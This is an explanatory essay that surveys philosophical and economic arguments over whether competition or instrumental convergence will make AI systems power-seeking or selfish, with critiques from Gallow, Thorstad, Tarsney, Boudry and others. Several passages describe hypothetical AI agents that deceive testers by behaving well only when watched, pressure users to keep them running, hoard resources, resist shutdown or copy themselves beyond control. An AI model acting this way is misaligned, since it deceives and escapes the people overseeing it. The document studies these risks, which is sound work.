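| Engineering first | Engineers | As in the first version | As in the first version |
| Banks adapt | Managers | Some banks automate themselves | They demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and strict ones relax their rules or lose importance |

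All three versions end in human extinction. Critch attributed this to competitive pressure to produce, which he described as a control loop that keeps favouring faster production, whoever provides it. He did not want readers to think of the process as an agent.

Replacing one company changes little. Suppose ten companies each have a tenth of a market. Nine automate and grow by 20% a year, while the tenth keeps its human managers and grows by 5%. After ten years, the tenth company's share has fallen to 2.8% and the automated share is 97.2%, whichever company holds out. If five companies hold out, the automated ones still have 79% of the market after ten years and about 93% after twenty. The result changes only if something closes the gap in growth rates, such as a tax on automation or an agreement among all ten.

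Critch therefore wanted every agent to have strong preferences against marginalising people. He also wanted to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and bring in more cooperative ways of doing business. He thought some robust processes could be good, such as competition among private regulators to find better ways of controlling AI.

The three stories illustrate Critch's claim but do not test it, because he wrote the endings himself. They also combine two traits, automation and indifference to people. In the discussion of the essay, Christiano objected that a company that served its shareholders' interests could automate just as fully and trade with the same partners. He thought an indifferent company's only advantage would be that it spent nothing on people, and that this advantage would be small.

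How much of their share of the economy an owner loses depends heavily on how much less they reinvest than others. Suppose growth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, and most owners reinvest 99%. After the economy has grown 10,000-fold, an owner who reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare will still have about 69% of their original share. An owner who reinvests only half will have about 1% of theirs.

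Critch replied that the advantage could come from copying. The easiest way for a group to gain influence may be to copy, or invest in, a part of society that cares only about efficiency, and each step may be too small to alarm regulators. Christiano asked why the efficient part would have been better at gaining influence in the first place, and the exchange did not settle that question.

Critch's prediction is about a population of companies and which of them come to control production. Every AI system in the web might still do what its users ask.

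### Hendrycks's premises

In 2023 Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, stated the selection argument in Darwinian terms. He argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may be a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens people's efforts to make AI systems safe. He concluded that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. This is a population-level prediction. He accepted that some developers might build altruistic systems, but expected less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

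He then argued that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions:

| Condition | How Hendrycks thinks AI meets it | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Companies and armies adapt agents to their own tasks and give them different rules | One developer supplies nearly everyone |
| Retention | Developers copy and modify earlier versions, or reuse their designs and training data, and agents imitate other agents | Developers train a trait out of each new version |
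| Differential fitness | Users adopt some agents more than others, and competitors imitate the successful ones | Users or regulators reject agents with the trait |

Hendrycks thought the conditions were easy to meet and that the only remaining question was how strong the selection would be. He expected it to be strong if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, and if companies or countries compete intensely.

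But his appendix gives a more exact version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. This version applies to one trait at a time, and the trait must be part of why some individuals leave more information behind. AI systems could easily meet these conditions for usefulness without meeting them for selfishness. If customers prefer accurate agents, accuracy will spread, but selfishness will spread with it only if the two are linked.

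Hendrycks's evidence for such a connection is mostly historical. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Modern neural networks perform better on a much wider range of tasks but are harder to understand, and ChatGPT users quickly found ways around its restrictions. This history supports the claim that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it includes no measurements of whether selfish systems spread faster than others.

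### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish, whatever the motive, when it helps propagate the agent's own information, often at the expense of others. His examples include parasites that hijack ants and AI systems that leave people jobless by automating their work. An AI system that helps researchers build more capable but less interpretable successors is also selfish in this sense, because it reduces human control.

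This broad definition of selfishness makes the conclusion easier to support and less alarming. A program that takes over bookkeeping could count as selfish without resisting anyone or gathering resources for itself. Hendrycks also usually calls systems selfish if they are altruistic towards other AI systems but not towards people, because helping similar systems helps spread similar information.

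He distinguishes selfishness from power-seeking. An agent that keeps all its resources may be less fit than one that gives up some of them to create other agents, which can then help one another. An agent may even sacrifice itself for its relatives. So selection need not favour the agent that hoards the most compute. In the earlier example of 100 agents, supporting new copies did not use up the spare compute. If it does, the agents that spread fastest may each hold very little, even though their lineage holds a great deal.

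For this reason, Hendrycks contrasts Bostrom's instrumental convergence, in which the same means are useful for almost any goal, with what he calls fitness convergence, in which competition would leave only one goal. If AI systems could edit their own values, those that valued their own propagation above everything else would tend to displace the rest, as minds that do nothing but work displace others in Bostrom's 2004 essay. A machine obsessed with paperclips would do badly against competitors without that obsession.

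### Why deception and power might pay

In Hendrycks's main example, one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options because it can break the law whenever this would be profitable and safe, though it may seldom do so. This resembles the reasoning in the optimality theorems, but Hendrycks uses it to explain why an agent's owner prospers and others copy the agent.

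More options help only if the agent uses them well. If a crime brings in £10,000 and the fine is £100,000, the crime is profitable on average only when the chance of being caught is below 10%. An agent that underestimates the risk will do worse than a law-abiding one. Customers may also prefer an agent they can trust, and a scandal could lead the developer to withdraw every copy at once.

Deception can also benefit an AI system when people judge it by what they can see. A system that knows more than its users may learn to give the answers they expect, because they reward answers that seem right. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road.

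Suppose 100 agents in a population of 1,000 are selfish, and 10 of these behave well whenever someone is watching. A test catches the other 90, and their owners shut them down. Selfish agents now make up 10 of 910, or 1.1% instead of 10%, but the test can't detect any of those that remain. If these ten then grow by a factor of 1.5 each round while the others hold steady, they will make up 39% of the population after ten rounds. Without that growth advantage, they will remain rare.

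Hendrycks argues that power and self-preservation bring similar advantages. An agent with more influence and resources is better at doing what its creator wants, so people are more likely to adopt it. It can also pressure its users to keep it. An agent that is deeply embedded in daily operations is harder to switch off and more likely to last.

Hendrycks considers whether AI systems might evolve to cooperate with people instead. Animals often help those who can return the favour, but he expects people to have little to offer once AI systems are much more capable. Animals also help relatives, and AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to people. He concludes that these mechanisms may lead AI systems to cooperate with one another but not with people.

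*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which covers a wider range of dangers, includes a version of the same argument.

### Controlling what spreads

Hendrycks proposes several overlapping safeguards because he thinks each has flaws. Developers could train systems on objectives that draw on many people's values. One version is a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain and vote. Developers could also add an artificial conscience, which is a separate module that blocks harmful actions. They could inspect a network's internals for signs of deception. In terms of the Price equation, these measures mainly change what new versions inherit.

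Other measures would change which systems grow. Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and he wants companies and countries to cooperate to remove competitive pressure. AI systems might also band together, with human help, to restrain any system that tried to dominate. He calls this group an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's term for the state. It would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and it could turn on people if its members colluded. He also advises against giving AI systems rights in the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to control which systems spread.

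People choose which AI systems to copy, but Hendrycks argues that competition constrains their choices. He gives the example of leaders in a war who believe that handing more control to AI carries a 10% risk of disaster and that refusing means certain defeat. They may accept the risk although they would never have chosen it freely. He therefore sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, and suggests that nearly all industrial AI development could count as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich later disputed this in *The Selfish Machine*, though they agreed that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger society.

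### Cowen asks for a model

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% and asked why someone so confident had not built an explicit model, as evolutionary biologists and economists often do. He also thought the paper's story about bad incentives, in which a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi led people to breed the snakes, was probably false.

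Cowen wanted any model to include people as the early selectors. He argued that, at least at first, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Most employers do not look for ruthless assistants, so he saw no clear reason for them to choose ruthless AI systems. He thought this might vary by industry and wondered whether finance was the one to worry about. Cowen was asking about a population, namely which kinds of AI system people's choices will make common.

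Hendrycks had partly anticipated this. He agreed that useful products spread, but argued that products which only appear useful can spread too. The two positions differ on how often users can tell which products are useful, and on whether competition lets them act on what they know. Both positions depend on quantities that neither author estimated.

Cowen also wanted a model to include contracts. Economists study how a "principal", such as an employer, can pay an "agent" to work well when the principal can't watch everything the agent does. Suppose an AI system can produce goods worth 100 at a cost to itself of 30, or make no effort and produce 40. Its owner charges a fixed fee of 60 and lets it keep the rest. The system then gains 10 by working and loses 20 by making no effort, so it works without supervision.

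This arrangement suits an agent that does not mind risk. An agent that dislikes risk would want some protection against bad luck, and that protection would weaken its reason to work hard. Cowen thought it would still do a fair amount of work in many cases. If it did none, people would stop investing in it, and selection would act against it.

The contract works only if the system values something its owner can offer and cannot get it more easily by theft. The first argument is relevant to both conditions, because people can offer resources to a system that values them as a means to its goals, but such a system may also have a reason to take them instead.

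The following year, economists began to supply the kind of models Cowen wanted. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) analysed whether market competition can stop machines that favour other machines from displacing those that serve efficient production.

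## 2023 to 2026: objections to the theorems, tried on selection arguments too

Cowen complained that the selection argument had no model. The argument from optimal agents already had several, and philosophers began to ask how far those models supported the conclusion that AI systems will seek power. Most of their objections can also be raised against the selection argument, though some fail there and others apply in a different form.

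### Helpful, pursued, and pursued to the end

Bostrom argued that certain means are useful, and that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), denies that this follows. He writes that being a billionaire might help him with his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on the costs, the risk of failure and the alternatives.

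Some people reply that acquiring resources would have little downside for a superintelligent system. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who makes this reply is assuming they know what the system desires, and under the orthogonality thesis we don't know that. He is right about downsides that an agent minds for their own sake, but his answer is less convincing about time and the risk of failure, which a more capable system could often reduce whatever it wanted.

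Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three increasingly strong claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third. Most people want some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

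Clark's reply in *The Veto Variable* (2026) starts from a particular threat, human override, instead of from power in general. Clark argues that if people can override an agent, its expected success is lower for almost any goal it regards as settled, without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. But Clark concedes that knowing an incentive's direction without its size does not give a prediction, so Thorstad's main point still stands.

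### What random desires favour

Gallow asks how much we could predict about an agent if we knew only that it was rational. He gives each possible outcome a random number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. The numbers are independent, and their distributions are symmetric around the same average. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

Gallow's outcomes include the agent's own choices. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π may therefore prefer not to stop calculating to seize resources, even if it could calculate more digits afterwards. Gallow points out that Turner and colleagues, like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, describe outcomes more coarsely, so that different acts can lead to the same outcome. He thinks the more detailed descriptions are the right ones for predicting behaviour in the real world.

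In a single decision, random desires are as likely to favour seizing a power station over knitting a scarf as the reverse, and the same is true of any other two acts. With three or more acts, however, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Suppose the first act leads to one outcome for certain, the second to either of two outcomes with equal probability, and the third to any of four. If the desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the agent chooses the first act 38% of the time, the second 33% and the third 29%, which matches the figures in Gallow's illustration. The value of the third act is an average of four numbers, so it is less often very high or very low, and the act is less often the best.

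Gallow calls this a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. He sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance. Becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what its improved self will choose.

Two more biases appear when an agent makes several choices in a row. One is toward keeping its present desires. Suppose an agent can either choose between prizes A and B now, or first adopt new desires that will make it choose A. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever of A and B it now prefers. If it changes them, it gets a third outcome, "A with altered desires". The strengths of its present desires for these three outcomes are independent draws, each equally likely to be the highest, so it keeps its desires two thirds of the time. Gallow therefore finds goal-content integrity the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.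 *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require even this, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has.

The other bias is toward choices that lead to further choices. Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and must take exactly one. It takes the first only if that is its favourite, so if each prize is equally likely to be the favourite, it waits with probability 90%. The counting is the same as for the hub and its end states.

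Gallow's Russian roulette example shows that this is different from a bias towards survival. An agent can stop and live, or pull the trigger with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, up to a maximum of ten pulls. It has eleven plans, from stopping at once to pulling ten times. If it is equally likely to adopt any of them, as Gallow supposes, it pulls the trigger at least once with probability 91%, and its chance of surviving the game is about 47%.

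He concludes that instrumental convergence as Bostrom states it is mostly false, and that there is no general bias towards survival, technology or resources. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either.

### An action that gathers resources

A reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a 2023 draft of Gallow's paper, objected that none of his models included an action like gaining resources, and proposed one that did. In the reader's model, a thousand numbers describe the world, which runs for a million steps, and the agent has random preferences over whole histories. Some actions change the numbers slightly, while others gather resources that allow larger changes later. The reader thought nearly all such agents would gather resources early and use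 them afterwards.

Gallow replied that he had wanted results about every decision, not about one scenario. He saw two opposing biases in how likely an AI is to choose plans that seek power. One favors these plans because resources open up choices, which makes such plans more numerous, and the other counts against them because they leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias was stronger.

A small example contains both. An agent can accept one certain outcome now, or try to gain resources that would let it choose between two other outcomes. If the attempt fails, it ends up in a fourth. With normally distributed desires, the chance that it tries is as follows:

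| Chance that the attempt fails | Chance that the agent tries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 52% |

The agent is more likely than not to try, however bad its chances. If it could choose now between two certain outcomes instead of one, a 50% risk of failure would make it more likely to decline. So which bias is stronger depends on the decision, as Gallow said. But his conclusion about resources also depends on not specifying what resources do. If they let an agent choose among more outcomes, the third bias he identifies favours acquiring them.

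The last row of the table looks absurd because random desires make failure no worse, on average, than anything else. A real agent that fails to seize a data centre will probably be shut down, and it then could not achieve most goals developers would want to give it. That risk discourages reckless attempts, but it also gives the agent a reason to survive that Gallow's random draw of desires leaves out.

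### Power as a wider set of prospects

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends part of the thesis against both Gallow and Thorstad. Tarsney describes a situation by the set of lotteries an agent can bring about from it, each a list of final outcomes with their probabilities. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others.

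An agent's goals count as random if they meet three conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not change how probable a set of goals is (symmetry), no region of possible goals may have zero probability (regularity), and the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

Such an agent is more likely to choose the situation with the larger set of lotteries. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, because it can always shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Money or compute might have this effect if they improved the agent's chances at anything it tried. The agent would also take risks to get them. If its present situation is worth 0.6, a more powerful one is worth 0.8, and a failed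 attempt leaves it with 0, it will make the attempt as long as the chance of failure is below 25%.

Survival fits the definition well. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one the world produces without it. A surviving agent can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and usually has others to choose from. Tarsney admits that the case for resources is weaker, since it depends on the assumption that they help with every possible end.

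This conflicts with Gallow's result less than it seems to, because Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, while Gallow's may also care about how those outcomes come about. Tarsney thinks that if agents could have such preferences, they would no longer be certain to seek power but might still tend to, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it.

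Most real choices are trade-offs in which neither set of options contains the other. Tarsney proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. His example has four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to one half and leave the others with one sixth each.

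| Utilities of the four outcomes | Value of ruling one out | Value of raising one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 | rule one out |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | raise one |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | indifferent |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance at the best outcome. Unless we know which kind is more common, we can't say which situation gives an agent more power in a sense that predicts behaviour.

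The difficulty shrinks when an agent could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost for certain. Almost any agent would prefer this to almost any other situation, but it might not accept the risks of trying. If near-absolute power is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent that expects 0.1 from not trying will try if its chance of success is above 10%, while one that expects 0.9 will try only if its chance is above 90%. Tarsney adds that convergence may have little predictive value in a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking more has serious downsides. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random.

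### Goals that somebody trained

Thorstad objects to counting goals because the count has no influence on anyone's behaviour. He can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those values, 18 would make a crime his best option, the same proportion that favoured the hub over shutdown. But he doesn't think he is decent by luck. Likewise, an AI system that has learned to accept shutdown need not be an unlikely exception, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it resist. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad objected that the theorems describe what might happen if designers used no judgement at all.

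The best reply is that designers do use judgement and still get goals they didn't intend. Thorstad discusses a system that researchers wanted to stack a red brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick, and it learned to turn the brick on end. Another system learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad answers that these were simple systems, and that modern language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

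This is weak evidence, because a model's answer about a hypothetical case may not match what it does with real tools and a task to finish. Thorstad's 2024 paper itself distinguishes understanding morality from being motivated by it, and GPT-4o's answer mostly shows understanding. The examples with bricks and keys are also limited, since neither system came close to disempowering anyone. Both sides need evidence about how advanced systems behave.

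Thorstad's other main objection imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state it might count sheep. If Dreamland has 97 places to settle and the hub leads to three others, then 97% of rearranged goals favour Dreamland. If we trust this count, we should conclude that we can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. One could reply that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, but that reply rejects the kind of counting used to show that the agent would avoid shutdown.

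Turner answers objections that redescribe the environment by saying that the encoding fixes the number of states. That answer does not help here, because Thorstad proposes to build the extra states. Thorstad's objection is strong against arguments that count states, but weaker against Omohundro's original argument, which does not count them. A robot that wants to win chess games has no use for shutdown or for Dreamland, because there is no chess in either.

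### The same objections against selection

Selection doesn't require optimal agents or goals, but Lewontin's three conditions must hold for the trait of gathering resources. In the table, "lighter" means the selection argument has less to prove, and "moved" means it has a comparable problem elsewhere.

| Objection to the theorems | Burden on the selection argument | What its defenders must show |
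|---|---|---|
| Real systems are not optimal | Lighter | Copies keep the trait |
| Goals are not drawn at random | Lighter | Some gathering variants arise |
| Useful is not the same as pursued | Moved | Gathering speeds growth after costs |
| Some power is not total power | Moved | Growth keeps rising with further resources, or small holdings add up |
| The verdict depends on the description | Moved | The result holds for the right unit |
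| Power does not rank all options | Lighter, then moved | The ranking of growth rates lasts |

**Optimality.** Selection needs no assumption about intelligence, but it needs accurate copying. Suppose the hoarders grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, the number of frugal agents stays level, and some copies of hoarders turn out frugal. If 60% of copies keep the habit, the number of hoarders is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 each round, and hoarding dies out. While hoarders are rare, more than two thirds of copies must keep the habit for it to spread. Developers who reliably retrained it out of half the copies would therefore keep it from spreading, at least until the growth factor rose above 2.

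**Random goals.** Biased training weakens the selection argument less than it weakens the theorems. If training makes only one system in a million a hoarder, a prediction that a particular system will hoard is almost certainly wrong, but selection can still make hoarders common. With the same growth factors and perfect copying, hoarders that begin as 1% of a population pass half in the twelfth round. Hoarders that begin as one in a million are ten thousand times rarer but take only about three times as long, passing half in the thirty-fifth round.

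This advantage has limits. Selection cannot favor hoarders if none ever appear, and a handful may disappear by chance before they can multiply. The wait also gives people who are watching time to notice and respond. Thorstad's complaint about absent designers also applies here, because people choose which systems to copy. Whether that makes AI systems more like livestock than wild animals became a separate dispute.

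**Usefulness and pursuit.** Gallow's gap between having resources and pursuing them concerns an agent's reasons, which selection doesn't require. But resources that help an agent achieve its goals may not help it multiply. Suppose spare compute makes an agent 10% more productive, so that owners would run 10% more copies, but the higher bills lead 12% of owners to drop it. Its growth factor is 1.1 × 0.88, or about 0.97, so it declines although the compute is useful. The owners' higher bills play the same role here as the costs of pursuit in Gallow's argument.

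The selection argument can also become trivial in the way Gallow criticised. If power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Similarly, if fitness means how fast a variant's resources grow, the variants that gain resources fastest are the fittest by definition. The claim has content only if its defenders identify a trait beforehand, such as keeping machines after a job has finished, and then measure whether variants with that trait grow faster.

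**Some power and total power.** Selection may favour agents that acquire only modest resources. Suppose agents that keep no spare compute grow by a factor of 1.0, those that keep one unit by 1.2, those that keep two by 1.25, and those that keep three by 1.1, because the costs of keeping compute add up. Agents with two units come to dominate the population, and selection then keeps it at two. To reach the conclusion of disempowerment, a defender of the selection argument must show that acquiring more resources keeps increasing growth, which is as demanding as Thorstad's strongest claim.

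Thorstad's bank example doesn't rule out another way for AI systems to acquire resources. He doesn't rob a bank because robbery would conflict with his other values. But in Critch's production web, companies that don't want to dominate anyone can each hold modest resources that together make up most of what people need. A defender of this argument has to show that the total keeps growing at people's expense, since the agents' owners might keep the benefits instead.

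**Description.** The selection argument's conclusion depends on what one counts, just as the theorems' conclusion depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose a frugal product has 900 copies that use one unit of compute each, and a hoarding product has 100 copies that use 20 each. A round later, the frugal product has 1,800 copies, still using one unit each, while the hoarding product still has 100 copies, now using 60 each. Hoarders have fallen from 10% to 5.3% of copies but risen from 69% to 77% of compute. Both changes are real, whereas an arbitrary split of one end state into a million may not correspond to any real difference. Compute is the relevant measure for someone worried about who controls resources, but a forecast also needs the unit that people actually copy or drop, which may not be compute.

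**Ranking.** Growth factors are numbers, so they can rank any two variants in a given environment, including pairs that Tarsney's power relations leave unranked. The ranking may not last, though. If hoarders multiply by 1.5 in a period when compute is cheap and by 0.6 when it is expensive, they shrink by 10% over one period of each, and frugal agents that stay level gain on them. Filling the gaps in Tarsney's ranking requires information about how goals are distributed, while a selection forecast requires information about future prices, rules and rivals. That may be no easier to get, although past growth rates can at least be measured.

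The two arguments also suit different conditions. Convergence is most predictive when a single agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, but selection may then have few competitors to act on. Selection has the most competitors to act on in a crowded economy, where Tarsney expects convergence to predict little about any one agent. Both arguments could still apply if competition first made resource-gathering systems common and one of them later came within reach of near-absolute power.

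## 2023 to 2026: are AI systems bred or evolving freely?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich posted the first version of *The Selfish Machine* in November 2023 as a reply to Hendrycks, and later published it in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but deny that this is enough to conclude that the systems will become selfish. Dairy cows meet the conditions too, since they differ from one another, calves resemble their parents, and some cows leave more calves than others. But the farmer decides which cows those are, and Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are in much the same position.

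### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich rely on Peter Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher whose stricter conditions appear in Hendrycks's appendix. Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree. Populations differ, for example, in how accurately individuals are copied and in how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Empires are a marginal case because one can grow faster than its neighbours, but there is no clear point at which it reproduces. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without changing, which leaves no new variants to select from.

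*The Selfish Machine* argues that AI development is far from the standard biological case. Most animals inherit traits from one or two parents, whereas AI developers borrow from competitors and older systems, which tangles the lines of descent. A new AI system can also differ greatly from the last one, while most genetic changes are small. Most importantly, people who partly understand the systems decide what to change and which versions to keep. Harris makes a similar point about AI systems that design their successors. DNA mutations are random and roughly reversible, but a designer's changes have a direction.

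Bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from unrelated bacteria, without needing the right mutation themselves. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model might do something similar by working out what it needs to copy itself and survive, then finding the code. This kind of borrowing makes AI development less Darwinian and family trees less useful for explaining it, but it could also make a dangerous trait appear sooner.

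### What breeders select for

Biologists usually define domestication by who controls reproduction. By this standard house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. But many dogs descend from animals that people chose for their obedience and low aggression. Owners often killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions all held for these dogs, and selection made them meek.

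Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses a minimal meaning, which includes dog breeding, to argue that AI systems undergo natural selection. But he bases his prediction of selfishness on cases of blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks had ignored the distinction because it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold. It does affect which traits spread, so Boudry and Friederich are right that the conditions alone don't support his conclusion.

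At present, people decide which AI systems to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. Buyers generally want helpful systems, and companies have a strong incentive to fix chatbots that encourage suicide or urge people to leave their spouses, according to an article on Human Progress. If developers discard versions that show signs of deceit or a desire for dominance, those traits are a disadvantage. But breeding does not always make systems safe, since an army could keep only its deadliest drones, just as some people bred dogs to fight.

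The point about definitions does not refute Hendrycks's other argument, that competition prevents people from choosing what they want. *The Selfish Machine* answers that argument with examples from aviation and nuclear power, which became safer in competitive industries. Airlines advertise their safety records, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am that led to expensive settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. Competition therefore need not make a technology more dangerous if customers, regulators and courts penalize unsafe companies.

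Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has many more uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. They see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness. However, the comparison with aircraft and reactors supports their view only where danger is visible. A plane crash makes the news, and the airline pays for it. An assistant that quietly keeps spare compute may look efficient to its owner while harming somebody else, so buyers would have no reason to reject it.

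### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels gave a more worried account in *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS. The term refers to AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. The three researchers think such systems may emerge soon. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control.

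Developers already breed prompts and whole models by producing variants, testing them and keeping the best. In Tierra, an early simulated ecosystem, small programs evolved freely, but only inside a sealed simulation. They copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites emerged, and then parasites of the parasites, although nobody had selected for either.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model modify it, and tests the result. Because the agents write code, a successful change can also make them better at improving themselves. Müller and colleagues think techniques like this bring AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that decide which agents have descendants, and that no agent copies itself outside the experiment.

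Boudry is right that the Darwin Gödel Machine fits Müller and colleagues' definition of a breeder scenario. But that definition combines control over what succeeds with the power to stop the copying, and people can have one without the other.

| Case | Where new variants come from | What decides which ones spread | Who can stop the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeding | Mating and mutation | Breeders' preferences | Breeders |
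| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model rewrites the agents | Coding tests that people chose | The researchers |
| Models with published weights | Many users modify them | Many users' preferences | No single person |
| Tierra | Random changes to the programs | Competition for memory and processing time | Whoever runs the simulation |
| AI system copying itself across the internet | Errors, or its own changes | Finding compute and avoiding removal | Possibly nobody |

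Models with published weights are the main problem for the comparison with farming. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that the domestication argument assumes central control, whereas hobbyists, companies and other users can easily copy and modify these models. They think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that thousands of farmers with different aims bred medieval crops, and that a variety of aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will end up selfish.

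His answer counters the claim that everything will converge on one type, but it works less well against the risk that somebody releases a system nobody can recall. If 1,000 independent groups each have a 0.1% chance of doing this in a year, the probability that at least one of them does is about 63%.

Müller and colleagues add that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions that evade filters. Boudry calls this breeding by people with bad aims, and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. This seems to explain correctly where the harm comes from. It matters less for predicting how a population of AI systems will change, because an addictive system can come to hold more resources no matter who wanted it to be addictive.

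According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, the three want human control over AI reproduction to be central, "absolute and complete". Models whose weights anyone can download are already outside such control.

### Selecting for intelligence

Selecting cows for their milk doesn't make them better at escaping. Müller and colleagues think AI is different because developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people stay in control. Boudry replies that programmers have spent decades making chess programs stronger without making them harder to control.

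The chess example shows that greater ability doesn't automatically produce a wish to escape. But a program that did try to escape would benefit much more from skill at writing code and persuading people than from skill at chess. Müller and colleagues also need to explain why a capable system would use its skills to escape. Instrumental convergence would be one explanation, although Boudry considers that argument weak. Otherwise, the tendency to escape would have to arise by accident or through training, and then spread.

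### The letter and the reply

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter, which PNAS published in July 2026. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but argues that *Evolvable AI* overstates how close we are to it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defend their warning in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), published with the letter, and Boudry answered them in a further essay.

Müller and colleagues argue that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can find rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has a 9.5% chance of revealing the problem, and testers would need about 30,000 uses for a 95% chance. A million uses after release would produce about 100 failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that this is a risk but points out that people bred dogs for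 millennia without understanding genetics. *The Selfish Machine* had already mentioned the potato, whose cultivated varieties sometimes turned poisonous. A farmer can stop planting a bad variety, but millions of copies of a model may be running before the first failure.

**Deception.** The reply argues that a deceptive AI system could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire other abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variations. Boudry doubts that language models deceive in the biological sense. Deceptive wing markings help a moth survive and leave more copies of its genes, but a deployed model doesn't leave more copies of itself by misleading a user. He thinks models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing, which is also why they can produce declarations of love.

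The argument about copies is weaker than it looks, because customers renew products that seem to work. If a product that hides its mistakes sells better than an honest one, its developer will run more copies of it and probably base the next version on it. Boudry observes that developers retrain models caught deceiving people, but this applies only to deception that somebody catches. Nobody in the exchange measures which effect is larger.

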